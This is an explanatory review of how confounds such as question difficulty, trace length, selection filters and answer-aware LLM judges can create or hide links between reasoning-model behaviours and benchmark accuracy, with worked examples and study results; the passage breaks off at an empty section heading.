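# Controlling confounds in links between benchmark accuracy and model behaviour

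## How a link between accuracy and behaviour is measured, and what can imitate one

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. This working, called the reasoning trace, can run to thousands of words, and much of it reads like someone thinking aloud. For example, the model may set up an equation, write "wait", try a smaller case, or write that it may have misread the question. A behavioural marker is a countable feature of a model's output, such as a self-correction or an expression of doubt. Many papers report that accuracy is higher (or lower) for traces or models with more of a given marker.

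A link between behaviour and accuracy is interesting mainly if the behaviour has something to do with the result. If self-correction improves answers, developers should train for it. If doubt tends to come before errors, a user could treat it as a warning. But a behavioural marker and a right answer can also occur together for unrelated reasons, such as one set of traces coming from harder questions than the other, and a table of averages looks the same in either case.

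### Benchmarks, rewards and a number puzzle

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's accuracy is the share it gets right. GSM8K, for example, consists of school arithmetic word problems, and AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that such a score reveals little about how a model reached its answers. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model whose training data included the phrase "appeal to ignorance" can pick the right option from memory, without reasoning.

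So researchers look at the traces, which also have problems. Nwadike and colleagues discuss experiments in which other researchers paraphrased, shortened or corrupted a written trace and found that the model's answer could stay the same. A marker describes only the text, and it is usually harder to establish whether the computation behind the text went the same way. Most companies also hide the traces of their proprietary models, according to *TRACE* (2026), so the evidence comes disproportionately from open models.

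Much of what reasoning models do in their traces comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and a reward makes the successful ones more likely in future. The training guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that this method is appealing because a program can check a maths answer even when nobody can easily demonstrate how to reach it. Usually, as *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, the model writes its trace and puts its final answer inside a marked box. A program finds the answer there (answer extraction), compares it with the answer key, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from 2025, was also rewarded for keeping to the required layout, but not for the content of its trace, according to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026). Transformer's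 *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that all the major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning.

DeepSeek-R1 began to check its work as its accuracy rose, although training did not reward it for checking. The checking may have caused the gain in accuracy, but the correlation alone can't show this. Nearly everything about a model's output changes during a training run, and any two quantities that both rise over the same period will correlate.

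Several experiments on such behaviours use Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing a few given whole numbers. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), the player must use every number exactly once and may use the results of earlier steps. *LLM-First Search* (2025) allows a number to go unused. With the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a target of 10, one solution is 5 + 4 = 9, then 3 − 2 = 1, then 9 + 1 = 10, then 10 × 1 = 10.

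Countdown is convenient because a program can generate unlimited puzzles and check any solution instantly. A puzzle with four numbers has 1,152 search paths: six possible pairs and four operations at the first step, three pairs and four operations at the second, and one pair and four operations at the last. With six numbers, the size that *ChainSearch* (2026) uses, there are 2,764,800. Many of these paths are dead ends, where a solver has to back up and try something else. Because the task consists almost entirely of backtracking, a link between backtracking and accuracy on Countdown may not carry over to other kinds of questions, such as those about organic chemistry.

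### Who counts the markers

The easiest way to count markers is to search each trace for a list of words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". This misses self-correction that uses none of those words, and it wrongly counts "wait" in a problem about a bus stop. Most recent work therefore uses an LLM judge, a second language model that receives all or part of the trace with written definitions of the behaviours and labels each one, typically as present or absent.

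Researchers check a judge by comparing its labels with those of people or of other judges. Raw agreement can flatter. Suppose a marker occurs in 10% of traces and a useless judge answers "absent" every time. It agrees with a careful human reader on 90% of traces. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of traces on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 0 for the useless judge, because p_o and p_e are both 0.9, and it is 1 when the raters agree on every trace.

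Which traces a judge errs on matters more than how often it errs. Errors spread randomly across right and wrong answers mostly make a link look weaker. But if the judge is more likely to find "well-placed confidence" in a trace when the final answer is visibly correct, its errors correlate with accuracy and can create a link where none exists.

### Between models, between questions, within a question

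"Accuracy goes with behaviour" can refer to at least three comparisons, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

A between-model link has one data point per model. In *MMR-Life*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) plotted 14 models on image-based questions and found that those with longer outputs tended to score higher, with some clear exceptions. Models also differ in size, training data, developer and much else, any of which could affect both output length and score. In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026), a study of coding agents, the length of an agent's written conclusion correlated at −0.32 with one quality score, which means length alone explained about 10% of the variation in that score. But some models write longer conclusions than others, and once the analysis accounted for model, condition, task and code base, length explained a further 0.4%.

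A between-question link is measured on one model, with one data point per question. The obvious confound is difficulty. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, found that wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark were more than twice as long as right ones, roughly as one would expect if hard problems take more writing and the model also gets them wrong more often.

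To measure a within-question link, the researcher has one model answer the same question many times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the traces differ, and some reach the correct answer while others don't. The question's difficulty cannot explain these differences because it is the same for every trace.

These need not agree. The textbook case in psychology is speed and accuracy. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, note that faster people are generally also more accurate, but any one person who hurries makes more mistakes. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found something similar in records of people solving visual grid puzzles. On a given puzzle, successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones. Across puzzles the link had the opposite sign, because people solve easy puzzles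 both more often and more quickly. When all the attempts are pooled, the two links nearly cancel, and time and success appear almost unrelated.

A link that holds across groups can also be absent within them. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compares how confident models are in different languages with how much their answers depend on their written reasoning. The correlation is −0.97 across languages but −0.01 across questions within a single language. The language-level correlation may still be real, since a cause that operates on whole languages, such as patchy knowledge of a language with little training text, would produce this pattern. But it can't be treated as a fact about individual questions.

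The same caution applies to models. Suppose training gave one model the habit of checking every answer, and the habit helps. Every trace from that model then has the marker, so a within-question comparison has no traces without it to compare against. Only a comparison between models could detect the benefit, and it would also pick up every other difference between them. Still, the within-question link is the closest of the three to what people usually mean, which is that a model does better on a problem when it behaves in a certain way.

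### Lift, and how difficulty can fake it

The simplest measure of a link is lift, which Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, define as follows:

lift = P(correct | marker) − P(correct | no marker)

Lift is P(correct | marker) minus P(correct | no marker). The first term is estimated as the share of traces with the marker that end in a correct answer, and the second as the same share for traces without it. If 70% of marked traces and 60% of unmarked ones are correct, the lift is +10 percentage points.

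A model might produce 100 traces on an easy question and 100 on a hard one, getting the easy question right 90% of the time and the hard one 30%. The marker, an expression of doubt, appears in 20% of the easy traces and 80% of the hard ones. On each question, traces with the marker are right as often as traces without it.

| | With the marker | Without the marker | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 18 of 20 correct (90%) | 72 of 80 correct (90%) | 0 |
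| Hard question | 24 of 80 correct (30%) | 6 of 20 correct (30%) | 0 |
| All traces | 42 of 100 correct (42%) | 78 of 100 correct (78%) | −36 points |

The pooled lift of −36 points comes entirely from the mix of easy and hard traces, so it isn't evidence that doubt makes a model's answers worse. Hard traces make up 80% of the marked pile and 20% of the unmarked pile, a gap of 60 points, and the model's accuracy is 60 points lower on the hard question than on the easy one. Multiplying the two gaps (0.6 × −0.6) gives −0.36, or −36 points.

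Pooling can also make a helpful marker look harmful. If the marker raises accuracy by 10 points on both questions, marked traces are right 100% of the time on the easy question and 40% on the hard one. The marked pile now has 20 + 32 = 52 correct answers, and the unmarked pile still has 78. The pooled lift is −26 points, even though the behaviour helps on every question in the set. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

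### Confounds, mediators and selection

Difficulty in that example is a confound, a third factor that affects both the marker and accuracy and so produces or distorts a link between them. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical case. Age raises the risk of both Alzheimer's disease and death, so anyone estimating how much the disease itself shortens lives has to account for age. In work on language models, it helps to also count factors that affect how researchers measure the marker or accuracy as confounds. For example, a grading program that fails to recognise some right answers can distort a link as badly as a hard question can.

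A mediator is a step on the causal path. In another example from Schuler and colleagues, poverty affects diet and diet affects the heart, so diet is part of how poverty harms the heart. Comparing only rich and poor people with identical diets removes some of the effect under study. Adjusting for a mediator, unlike adjusting for a confound, is therefore a mistake if the aim is to learn the total effect.

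A selection effect comes from how cases entered the sample. Suppose a marker, an interesting self-correction, is unrelated to correctness in a set of 100 traces: 25 are right with the marker, 25 right without it, 25 wrong with it and 25 wrong without it. A researcher keeps every trace that is right or contains the marker, which removes only the 25 that are wrong without it. Among the remaining traces, those with the marker are right half the time and those without it are always right, a lift of −50 points that did not exist before. Filters like this can be hard to spot afterwards. A common one discards every trace that hit a length limit, and long traces differ from short ones in both their markers and their accuracy.

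No statistical test can tell whether a third factor reflects confounding, mediation or selection. Schuler and colleagues stress that the researcher has to decide beforehand, from knowledge of the subject, what causes what. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* cites other researchers who showed that confounding, mediation and selection can all produce the same regression coefficient.

### The trouble with length

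In practice, this problem is most serious for trace length, because length can be a confound or a mediator, depending on what the study is about.

Trace length is a confound because it can link a word to failure even when the word means nothing. If a model inserts "wait" at random, on average once per 1,000 words, about 63% of 1,000-word traces will contain at least one "wait", and about 95% of 3,000-word traces will. If long traces also fail more often, because a model that is stuck keeps writing, then traces containing "wait" will fail more often too. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) raises this issue of room for backtracking. The difference it reports between right and wrong traces was strongest on long mathematical traces and weaker on a science benchmark with shorter ones. A researcher who wants to know whether the marker carries information beyond length should compare traces of similar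 length.

Suppose a researcher instructs a model to check its work. The model writes 200 more words per answer and finds some mistakes in the process, and its accuracy rises from 60% to 70%. Length is a mediator here, because the checking worked through the extra text. If the researcher compares checked and unchecked traces of equal length, much of the 10-point gain may disappear, and the researcher may report that checking is useless.

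The relationship between trace length and accuracy also differs between models. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems peaked at 93% among its moderately short traces and fell to 44% among the longest tenth. Accuracy stayed roughly flat for QwQ and Qwen3, which write at great length anyway. A single length correction for all three models would be too weak for DeepSeek-R1 and too strong for QwQ and Qwen3.

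When it is unclear whether length is a confound or a mediator, it makes sense to report the link both with and without adjusting for length. A link that remains after the adjustment is more than a by-product of measured length. If it disappears, length could still be either one, since adjusting for a confound or a mediator would remove the link.

### A regression with question effects

To compare traces on the same question, and of similar length, across a whole benchmark at once, researchers fit an equation such as this one:

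correct_ij = b·marker_ij + g·log(length_ij) + question effect_i + error_ij

The letter i numbers the questions, and j numbers the traces that the model wrote for each question. The variable correct_ij is 1 if trace j on question i ended in the right answer and 0 otherwise, and marker_ij is 1 if that trace has the marker and 0 otherwise (a count also works). The coefficient b, which the researcher wants to estimate, is the difference in the chance of a right answer between marked and unmarked traces of the same length on the same question. The coefficient g measures how accuracy changes with length. Because the model uses the logarithm of length, every doubling changes accuracy by the same amount, 0.69·g, whether the trace goes from 500 words to 1,000 or from 5,000 to 10,000.

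The question effect is a separate baseline for each question. It accounts for whatever all the traces on that question have in common, such as the question's difficulty, subject and phrasing. The error term is everything else that made a trace succeed or fail. If the data come from several models, the equation also needs a baseline for each model.

Subtraction gives the same result. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the averages for each question from the values of its traces, then checks whether the remainders correlate. In the example with the easy and the hard question, ignoring length, marked and unmarked traces on the easy question both average 0.9, so both average zero after subtraction. The same happens on the hard question, so b = 0, which is the true value. If one baseline is used for both questions instead of one for each, b becomes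 −0.36, which is the pooled lift.

Without the length term, b is a weighted average of the accuracy differences on individual questions. Each question's weight is n·p·(1 − p), where n is its number of traces and p is the share that have the marker. A question with 100 traces has a weight of 25 if half are marked, about 1 if 99 are marked, and zero if all are marked. So b mostly reflects questions on which the model sometimes shows the behaviour and sometimes doesn't. Questions that the model always or never gets right can show no difference in accuracy. Some researchers drop them, and their results then apply only to questions of middling difficulty for that model. The method needs repeated answers to each question, because a question with a single trace offers no comparison and gets a weight of zero. It also needs a good number of questions, because the marker may help on some and hurt on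 others. If it does, 1,000 traces from 10 questions can give a much less precise estimate for the whole benchmark than 1,000 traces from 100 questions, and the margin of error should reflect that.

The equation can't account for unmeasured differences between traces. The main worry is that early success may cause the behaviour. For example, a model that happens to find the right approach in its second sentence may well write the rest in a confident tone. Nyandwi and colleagues warn of this in connection with lift. Question effects don't remove the problem, because one trace can have a lucky start when another trace for the same question doesn't.

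### Other ways to get a false link

Difficulty and length are the most general confounds. Four others are more particular to language models.

Answer format can imitate a link when a model solves a problem correctly but writes the answer in a form the checking program doesn't expect, a possibility that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions for mathematics. If chatty traces do this more often than terse ones, chattiness will look like a cause of error. Prompt wording, including the template of fixed text and special symbols around each question, can bring out a certain style and separately raise or lower accuracy, so the two change together when the wording changes. A persona is a character, such as an expert or a warm friend, in whose voice the model writes. It usually comes with a paragraph of description or a set of training texts, and if those contain useful facts or worked solutions,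 the effect of that content will be mistaken for an effect of the character. Training overlap can raise a model's score on a benchmark and also teach it the style of the training material that contained the benchmark's questions, so that style will seem to go with ability.

Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two degrees of overlap between training data and a benchmark: practice on the same type of task, and exposure to the test questions. They suggest that a model that has seen three GSM8K-style problems may have to work out the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 can do the next by something like muscle memory. A model that has seen the test question itself may only need to recall the answer.

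### Adjusting and intervening

Researchers can deal with a confound in two broad ways. The first is statistical control, in which they leave the traces unchanged and adjust the comparison, either with the regression above or by comparing traces that match on the confound. This takes little work, can be done with existing traces, and measures behaviour the model produces spontaneously. However, it covers only the confounds that researchers have thought of and measured properly. For example, if they use human-rated difficulty as a proxy for how hard a question is for the model, any difficulty the ratings miss still confounds the result.

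Under experimental control, researchers change something and observe the result. They might randomly decide, for each run, whether the prompt tells the model to check its work. They can delete a passage from a trace and let the model continue from there, or fine-tune two copies of a model on different example traces. They can also strengthen or weaken a feature by altering the model's internal activations while it writes, which is called steering. Random assignment balances confounds on average, including ones nobody has thought of, and the order of events is known because the intervention comes first.

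Interventions on text rarely change only the behaviour being studied. An instruction to check one's work also makes the trace longer and may change how the model lays out its final answer. Example traces full of self-correction also contain mathematics. Random assignment can therefore show that the instruction raised accuracy without showing that the checking was responsible. To test that, the experiment needs a comparison group that gets everything except the behaviour, such as an equally long instruction with different content, or example traces with the same solutions but the self-corrections removed. Even then, a "wait" that a researcher forces into the text may not have the same effect as one the model writes when it is about to notice a mistake.

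## Longer traces and repeated checking: comparing answers to the same question

Early work on reasoning models suggested that longer thinking gives better answers. DeepSeek-R1's traces grew as its accuracy rose in training, and other developers found that models scored higher when they thought for longer on average. The S1 experiment lengthened traces directly by adding the word "wait" to the end of a trace. This made the model continue and often recheck its work, and accuracy improved.

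Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, came to what looks like the opposite conclusion. They had four open models answer each question 20 times, then scored only the shortest trace, only the longest, or one at random. These are the average accuracies on three mathematics competitions:

| Model | Shortest of 20 | Random | Longest of 20 |
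|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The longest trace was the worst choice for every model. The shortest trace beat a random one by a smaller margin, and not in every case. On the 2025 AIME, for example, QwQ-32B scored 66.7% with its shortest traces and 72.3% with random ones.

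Both sets of results can be true. S1 added text to traces that would otherwise have stopped. Hassid and colleagues compared traces that had stopped on their own, and also found that harder questions need longer traces. So a model may need 15,000 words for a hard problem and 2,000 for an easy one, but its longest attempt at either may still be the most likely to be wrong.

Length limits can produce this pattern artificially. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 16 traces per problem from a small reasoning model and capped each at 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words). On MATH500, a set of competition problems, 17.7% of traces hit the cap and counted as wrong. Including them would make the longest traces all wrong because the cap had cut them off. Mallappa therefore compared only traces that reached an answer, as Hassid and colleagues also did in this comparison.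 Among these, a right trace was still shorter than a wrong trace for the same problem about 72% of the time on MATH500 and 64% of the time on GSM8K.

### Three markers in ten models

Feng and colleagues asked whether a trace's length itself matters or stands in for something else about the trace. They tested ten reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek-R1, two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, three sizes of Qwen 3 and two of gpt-oss. The mathematics questions came from HARP, a collection of 5,409 American competition problems sorted by people into six difficulty levels. The researchers drew 50 questions from each level and added all 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test. With 16 traces per question, each model produced 4,800 mathematics traces and about 3,200 science traces.

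They measured length in characters because models divide text into tokens differently. Their next marker, the review ratio, is the share of a trace's characters that go back over earlier work. To calculate it, a program split each trace into passages at phrases such as "wait", "alternatively" and "let me double-check". An LLM judge, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, then read each passage with the five before and the five after. It labelled a passage "progress" if later steps relied on what the passage produced, and "review" if the passage read, checked, restated, deleted or rewound existing material. A careful check of a calculation therefore counts the same as an idle restatement of the problem.

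The last marker is the abandoned-branch fraction, which the authors call the failed-step fraction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its own reasoning mode off, turned each trace into a diagram with one node per step and coloured the steps that belonged to failed attempts. The marker is the number of failed nodes divided by the total number of nodes, so a trace with 20 steps, 5 of them in failed attempts, scores 0.25. An attempt counts as failed only if the model that wrote the trace gave up on it, so a trace that goes directly to a wrong answer scores zero.

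To check the review labels, the authors labelled 30 traces by hand and compared the results character by character:

| | Judge: review | Judge: progress |
|---|---|---|
| People: review | 53.8% | 10.2% |
| People: progress | 1.2% | 34.8% |

The judge and the human labellers agreed on 88.6% of the text, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.77, which is good for this kind of judgement. The judge missed 16% of the text that people labelled as review but mislabelled only 3% of the progress, so the measured ratios are somewhat low. All 30 hand-labelled traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 235B, so this check does not cover Claude, which was the exception in the results.

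The evidence that the diagrams are accurate is weaker. The authors report that the diagrams generally match the traces and that Claude's diagram code always ran without errors, but code can run without errors and still colour the wrong steps. Claude also saw the answer at the end of each trace, though not the answer key. If it recognised some answers as wrong, it may have coloured more of the steps leading to them as failed.

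### Subtracting the question, and dropping the easy and impossible ones

Feng and colleagues compared traces for the same question by subtracting the model's average correctness and length on that question from each trace's values. Suppose a model gets a question right in 12 of 16 attempts and writes 20,000 characters on average. A right trace of 17,000 characters becomes +0.25 for correctness (1 − 0.75) and −3,000 for length. A wrong trace of 26,000 characters becomes −0.75 and +6,000. They pooled these differences across questions for each model and calculated an ordinary correlation between correctness and length. A negative correlation means that longer traces tend to be right less often than shorter traces for the same question. They also fitted a regression with a baseline for each question, and wherever the correlation was statistically significant, the regression gave a significant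 result with the same sign.

Before correlating, they dropped every question that a model got right 16 times or wrong 16 times. This affects the size of the result. With x for the difference in the marker and y for the difference in correctness, the correlation is

r = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

On a question the model always gets right, y is zero for every trace. Such a question adds nothing to Σxy or Σy², but it adds to Σx² because the traces still vary in length. Keeping it would therefore pull r towards zero without changing its sign. If such questions contributed half of Σx², r would shrink to 0.71 times the reported value. So the reported correlations apply to questions on which the model is inconsistent, and they overstate how strongly the marker correlates with accuracy on the whole benchmark.

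Inconsistent questions can be a small minority. Mallappa found both right and wrong finished answers on 31 of 200 MATH500 problems and 96 of 300 GSM8K problems. Feng and colleagues had fewer than 100 usable traces at HARP's easiest level, about six questions' worth, and left that level out of their breakdown by difficulty. Each model also has its own set of inconsistent questions, so correlations for Claude and for a much smaller model are based partly on different problems.

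*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) kept all the questions and grouped them by how often Qwen3 models solved them. Trace length made little difference to accuracy on questions the models solved more than 75% of the time or at most 25% of the time. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest near the average length of the right answers and fell for traces that were much shorter or longer. Some of this peak may come from the method, because measuring each trace's length relative to the right answers for the same question automatically puts right answers near the middle. But if the peak is real, a single correlation between length and accuracy is a poor summary, because it can be negative even when very short traces also do badly.

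Attempts at the same question can also differ in temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. Feng and colleagues sampled most models at four temperatures, from 0.3 to 1.0. If a high temperature makes traces longer and less accurate, it would create a link between length and error within each question. A separate baseline for each temperature would remove this confound. They ran Claude only at 1.0, so temperature can't explain its results.

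### What goes with a right answer

For most of the ten models, shorter traces were more accurate on both mathematics and science. A lower review ratio also went with higher accuracy for most models, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on mathematics when it reviewed more. Of the three markers, only the abandoned-branch fraction was significantly linked to accuracy for every model on both sets of questions. All the models, including Claude, did better with fewer abandoned branches.

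In mathematics, the links between accuracy and both trace length and review were most consistent on the three hardest HARP levels. Results were mixed on easier questions, where some of the DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer traces and more review. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) also reports that the advantage of shorter answers to the same question becomes clear on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, trace length still predicted accuracy fairly reliably within difficulty levels, but the review ratio did so inconsistently.

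With 2,000 traces, even a correlation of about 0.04 passes the usual 5% significance test, so a statistically significant link can still be very weak. The abandoned-branch fraction was also one of 15 measures calculated from the diagrams, and the best of 15 will look somewhat better than it is. But the result was consistent across ten models, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

Comparing the models' averages gave no consistent pattern. Some models review a lot as a matter of style, which is a poor indication of how good they are.

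### Is length itself the problem?

A trace may be long because the model went wrong early. *Re²*, a 2026 paper on training models to start a problem afresh, sampled 128 answers per problem and again found that longer answers to the same problem were less accurate. In the cases it examined, the long answers had typically gone wrong near the start, for example by taking a bad approach or overanalysing the problem's assumptions, and the model rarely recovered however much more it wrote.

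Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested this more directly. From many answers to the same question, they paired a short trace with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan, as judged by a language model. If length itself reduced accuracy, the longer traces should be less accurate. Across 13 reasoning models on MATH-500, they were less accurate by only half a percentage point, and for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 they were about two points more accurate. So most of the accuracy loss associated with length seems to come from traces in which the model took a different, usually worse, route. Matching on the plan would also hide any harm that long thinking does by making a model change its plan, so the result is evidence against harm from verbosity but not against harm from switching plans.

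Wang and Reid also had a language model label the extra text in the longer traces without being told which traces were right. Elaboration and restatement were each as common when the longer trace was right as when it was wrong, but checking was more common when it was right. This may explain why the review ratio, which counts both useful checks and empty restatement, gives mixed results. Claude's review may contain more useful checks, though nobody has shown that this explains the exception.

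In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that repeated checking went with correct answers. They recorded what Qwen3-8B had established at each step of logic puzzles, planning problems and the 24 Game, a relative of Countdown. Compared with other traces of the same length on the same task, those in which the model re-checked a result for no new reason had 0.37 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer. But a re-check changed the model's verdict less than 5% of the time, so re-checking can't have fixed many errors. A model with a sound solution probably has more to re-check. The comparison is also between different puzzles, and the model may re-check more on easier ones.

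In *ARBOR*, Li and colleagues distinguish abandoning a dead end, which is sensible, from abandoning a line of reasoning that could still have worked. Among traces of equal length, even the second kind barely changed the odds of a wrong answer (odds ratio 1.07), although the detour typically took up about a fifth of the trace. Feng and colleagues combine both kinds in one fraction and don't control for length, which could be a confound or a mediator. Their regressions include one marker at a time, so they can't show whether abandoned branches matter apart from length.

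The direction of the link also depends on the model. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) splits traces into short and long at each model's median length. On hard problems, DeepSeek-R1 was right in 61% of short traces and 48% of long ones, but Qwen3-32B was right in 22% of short traces and 45% of long ones. The comparison includes only problems with traces of both kinds, though a problem could still contribute more traces to one group than the other. Any remaining difference in difficulty between the groups should favour short traces, so it is unlikely to explain why Qwen3-32B did better with long ones.

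Accuracy can also improve with hardly any change in these markers. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model with reinforcement learning and raised its test accuracy from 62.6% to 74.8%. The trained model's answers were not noticeably longer and did not use words such as "wait" more often, but they were better training data than the original model's own correct answers. Fine-tuning the original model on the trained model's answers raised its accuracy to 74.2%, compared with 63.4% when it was fine-tuned on its own correct answers.

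### Choosing among 64 answers

Feng and colleagues then ran two experiments that they describe as tests of causation. In one, each model answered all 30 problems from the 2025 AIME and every GPQA-Diamond question 64 times. For each question, the researchers kept either the shortest answer, the one with the lowest review ratio, the one with the smallest abandoned-branch fraction, or a random one. For Claude, they reversed the review rule and kept the answer with the highest ratio.

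Choosing answers by abandoned branches worked best. It helped every model on both tests, and on AIME it beat random choice by roughly 5–13%, depending on the model. Choosing by length or review ratio gave smaller gains for most models. Choosing the shortest answer did not help gpt-oss-120b, which fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that this model does slightly better with long traces on hard problems.

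This is useful for getting better answers without retraining a model. It is also a good check that the correlation wasn't a fluke, because the AIME questions were new to the analysis. But it is weak evidence of causation, because the researchers changed only which trace they kept, not the traces themselves. A doctor who picks the patients with the lowest temperatures will pick healthier people, but cooling the others won't cure them. Similarly, a small abandoned-branch fraction could be a sign that the model found a good approach early.

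The error bars also leave out uncertainty from the choice of problems. They come from redrawing the 64 answers to each problem, always with the same 30 AIME problems. Each problem accounts for 3.3 points of accuracy, so a different year's exam could give a noticeably different gain.

When Feng and colleagues published the paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, they changed "naive CoT lengthening" in the abstract to "naively using longer CoTs" (a CoT, or chain of thought, is a trace). The new wording fits the evidence better because they had not lengthened any traces.

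### Cutting out abandoned branches

In their other experiment, the researchers did change the trace. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, all on HARP questions, and had Claude locate the first and last abandoned branches in each. For each branch, they cut off everything after it and made three versions of the trace, one with the branch intact, one with it deleted, and one with a short summary in its place. The model continued eight times from each version, for a total of 11,520 continuations.

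| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Summary instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Each comparison used the same question and the same text before the branch, so an easier question or a better start can't explain the gain. For these traces, leaving the branch in lowered the model's chance of recovering.

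It is less certain that the branch did harm because it was *abandoned*. Every trace in the experiment had ended in a wrong answer, so any stretch of one was more likely than usual to contain something that misled the model. Deleting an equally long stretch of ordinary steps might also have helped. The experiment should have included that comparison, and making the same cuts in traces that ended correctly would have been useful too.

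With DeepSeek-R1, a summary of the failed working kept most of the gain, which suggests that the long working itself did more harm than a mention of the failed idea. With gpt-oss-120b's first branches, a summary recovered only 1.5 of the 8.4 points, so even a brief mention seems to have been a problem for that model.

These results do not mean that a model should explore less. Deleting a branch afterwards only removes the text of a failed attempt, whereas a model trained never to abandon an approach would have to stick with its first one. The experiment also did not test the review ratio, because the researchers did not add or remove checking separately.

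### Qwen's shortest answers to old competition problems

In an appendix, Feng and colleagues report repeating the 64-answer experiment on 180 further HARP questions from the three hardest levels. Claude, Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek-R1 improved much as they had on AIME. But Qwen's accuracy fell to zero when the shortest answer, or the one with the lowest review ratio, was chosen, even though Qwen had behaved like the other models on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond.

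The authors suspect training overlap. HARP's problems come from past competitions, and Qwen's developers may well have used them in reinforcement learning. Separate evidence, discussed later with random rewards, suggests that Qwen models saw some benchmark questions in training. Still, overlap is an odd explanation for a score of zero, because a model that has memorized an answer should be able to give it quickly, and its shortest traces should then be among its best.

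A fault in the output could also produce a zero, because a rule that picks the most extreme of 64 traces is very sensitive to rare failures. If one trace in ten were empty or broke off early, 99.9% of questions would have at least one such trace, and the rule would pick it nearly every time. An empty trace has the lowest possible length and contains no review, so both rules would fail. A fault alone would not explain why this happened on HARP but not on AIME, where the prompt was the same.

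The easiest test is to read the traces that the rules selected and check whether they contain finished attempts. If they do, researchers could alter the numbers in the HARP problems to change the answers but not the method. If overlap is the cause, Qwen should return to the usual pattern on the altered problems and keep failing on the originals. A more conclusive test would be to train two copies of an open model, one with the HARP problems and one with other problems of similar difficulty, and repeat the selection on both.

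The answer also affects the main results, because the mathematics correlations for the Qwen models also come from HARP. The two distilled DeepSeek models started out as Qwen models, so overlap could have distorted the mathematics results for five of the ten models. The abandoned-branch link also holds in the other five, and in all ten on the science questions.

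## Expressed confidence and doubt: when the judge of behaviour has seen the answer

A program can count the characters in a trace, but judging whether a model sounds confident and has good reason to be requires a reader. Nyandwi and colleagues used an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and showed it the correct answer to every question. They found that well-placed confidence almost always goes with right answers. The judge's knowledge of which answers were right could be enough to produce that result.

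The authors collected 15,282 traces from 15 fairly small open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Eight of the models take only text, and seven also take images. About half of each group are reasoning models, which the authors compared with ordinary models of the same family and size where possible. The text models answered questions from MATH-500, the logic test LogiQA2, and MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 fields of knowledge. The image models worked on visual puzzles, mathematics problems with pictures, and exam questions with figures.

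For each trace, the judge marked nine behaviours as present or absent. These six matter most here:

- Well-matched confidence (the authors call it "confidence calibration"): the model sounds about as sure as its reasoning warrants. A trace fails if it is clearly overconfident or underconfident.
- Expressed doubt: the model voices uncertainty or confusion, with or without good reason.
- Fitting knowledge: the model uses the right facts or methods for the subject.
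- Self-awareness: the model notes that the information given does not settle some point.
- Self-correction: the model revises an earlier claim.
- Hypothesis testing: the model considers alternatives.

In one trace that the judge marked for well-matched confidence, the model solves 2⁸ = 4ˣ, gets x = 4, and sounds more confident after each of several checks. In a trace with expressed doubt, the model has to work out which way a skater faces if she starts facing north and spins 2,250 degrees to her right. It works out that she ends up a quarter turn from north, wavers between east and west, and gets the answer wrong.

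### More doubt, but no better-placed confidence

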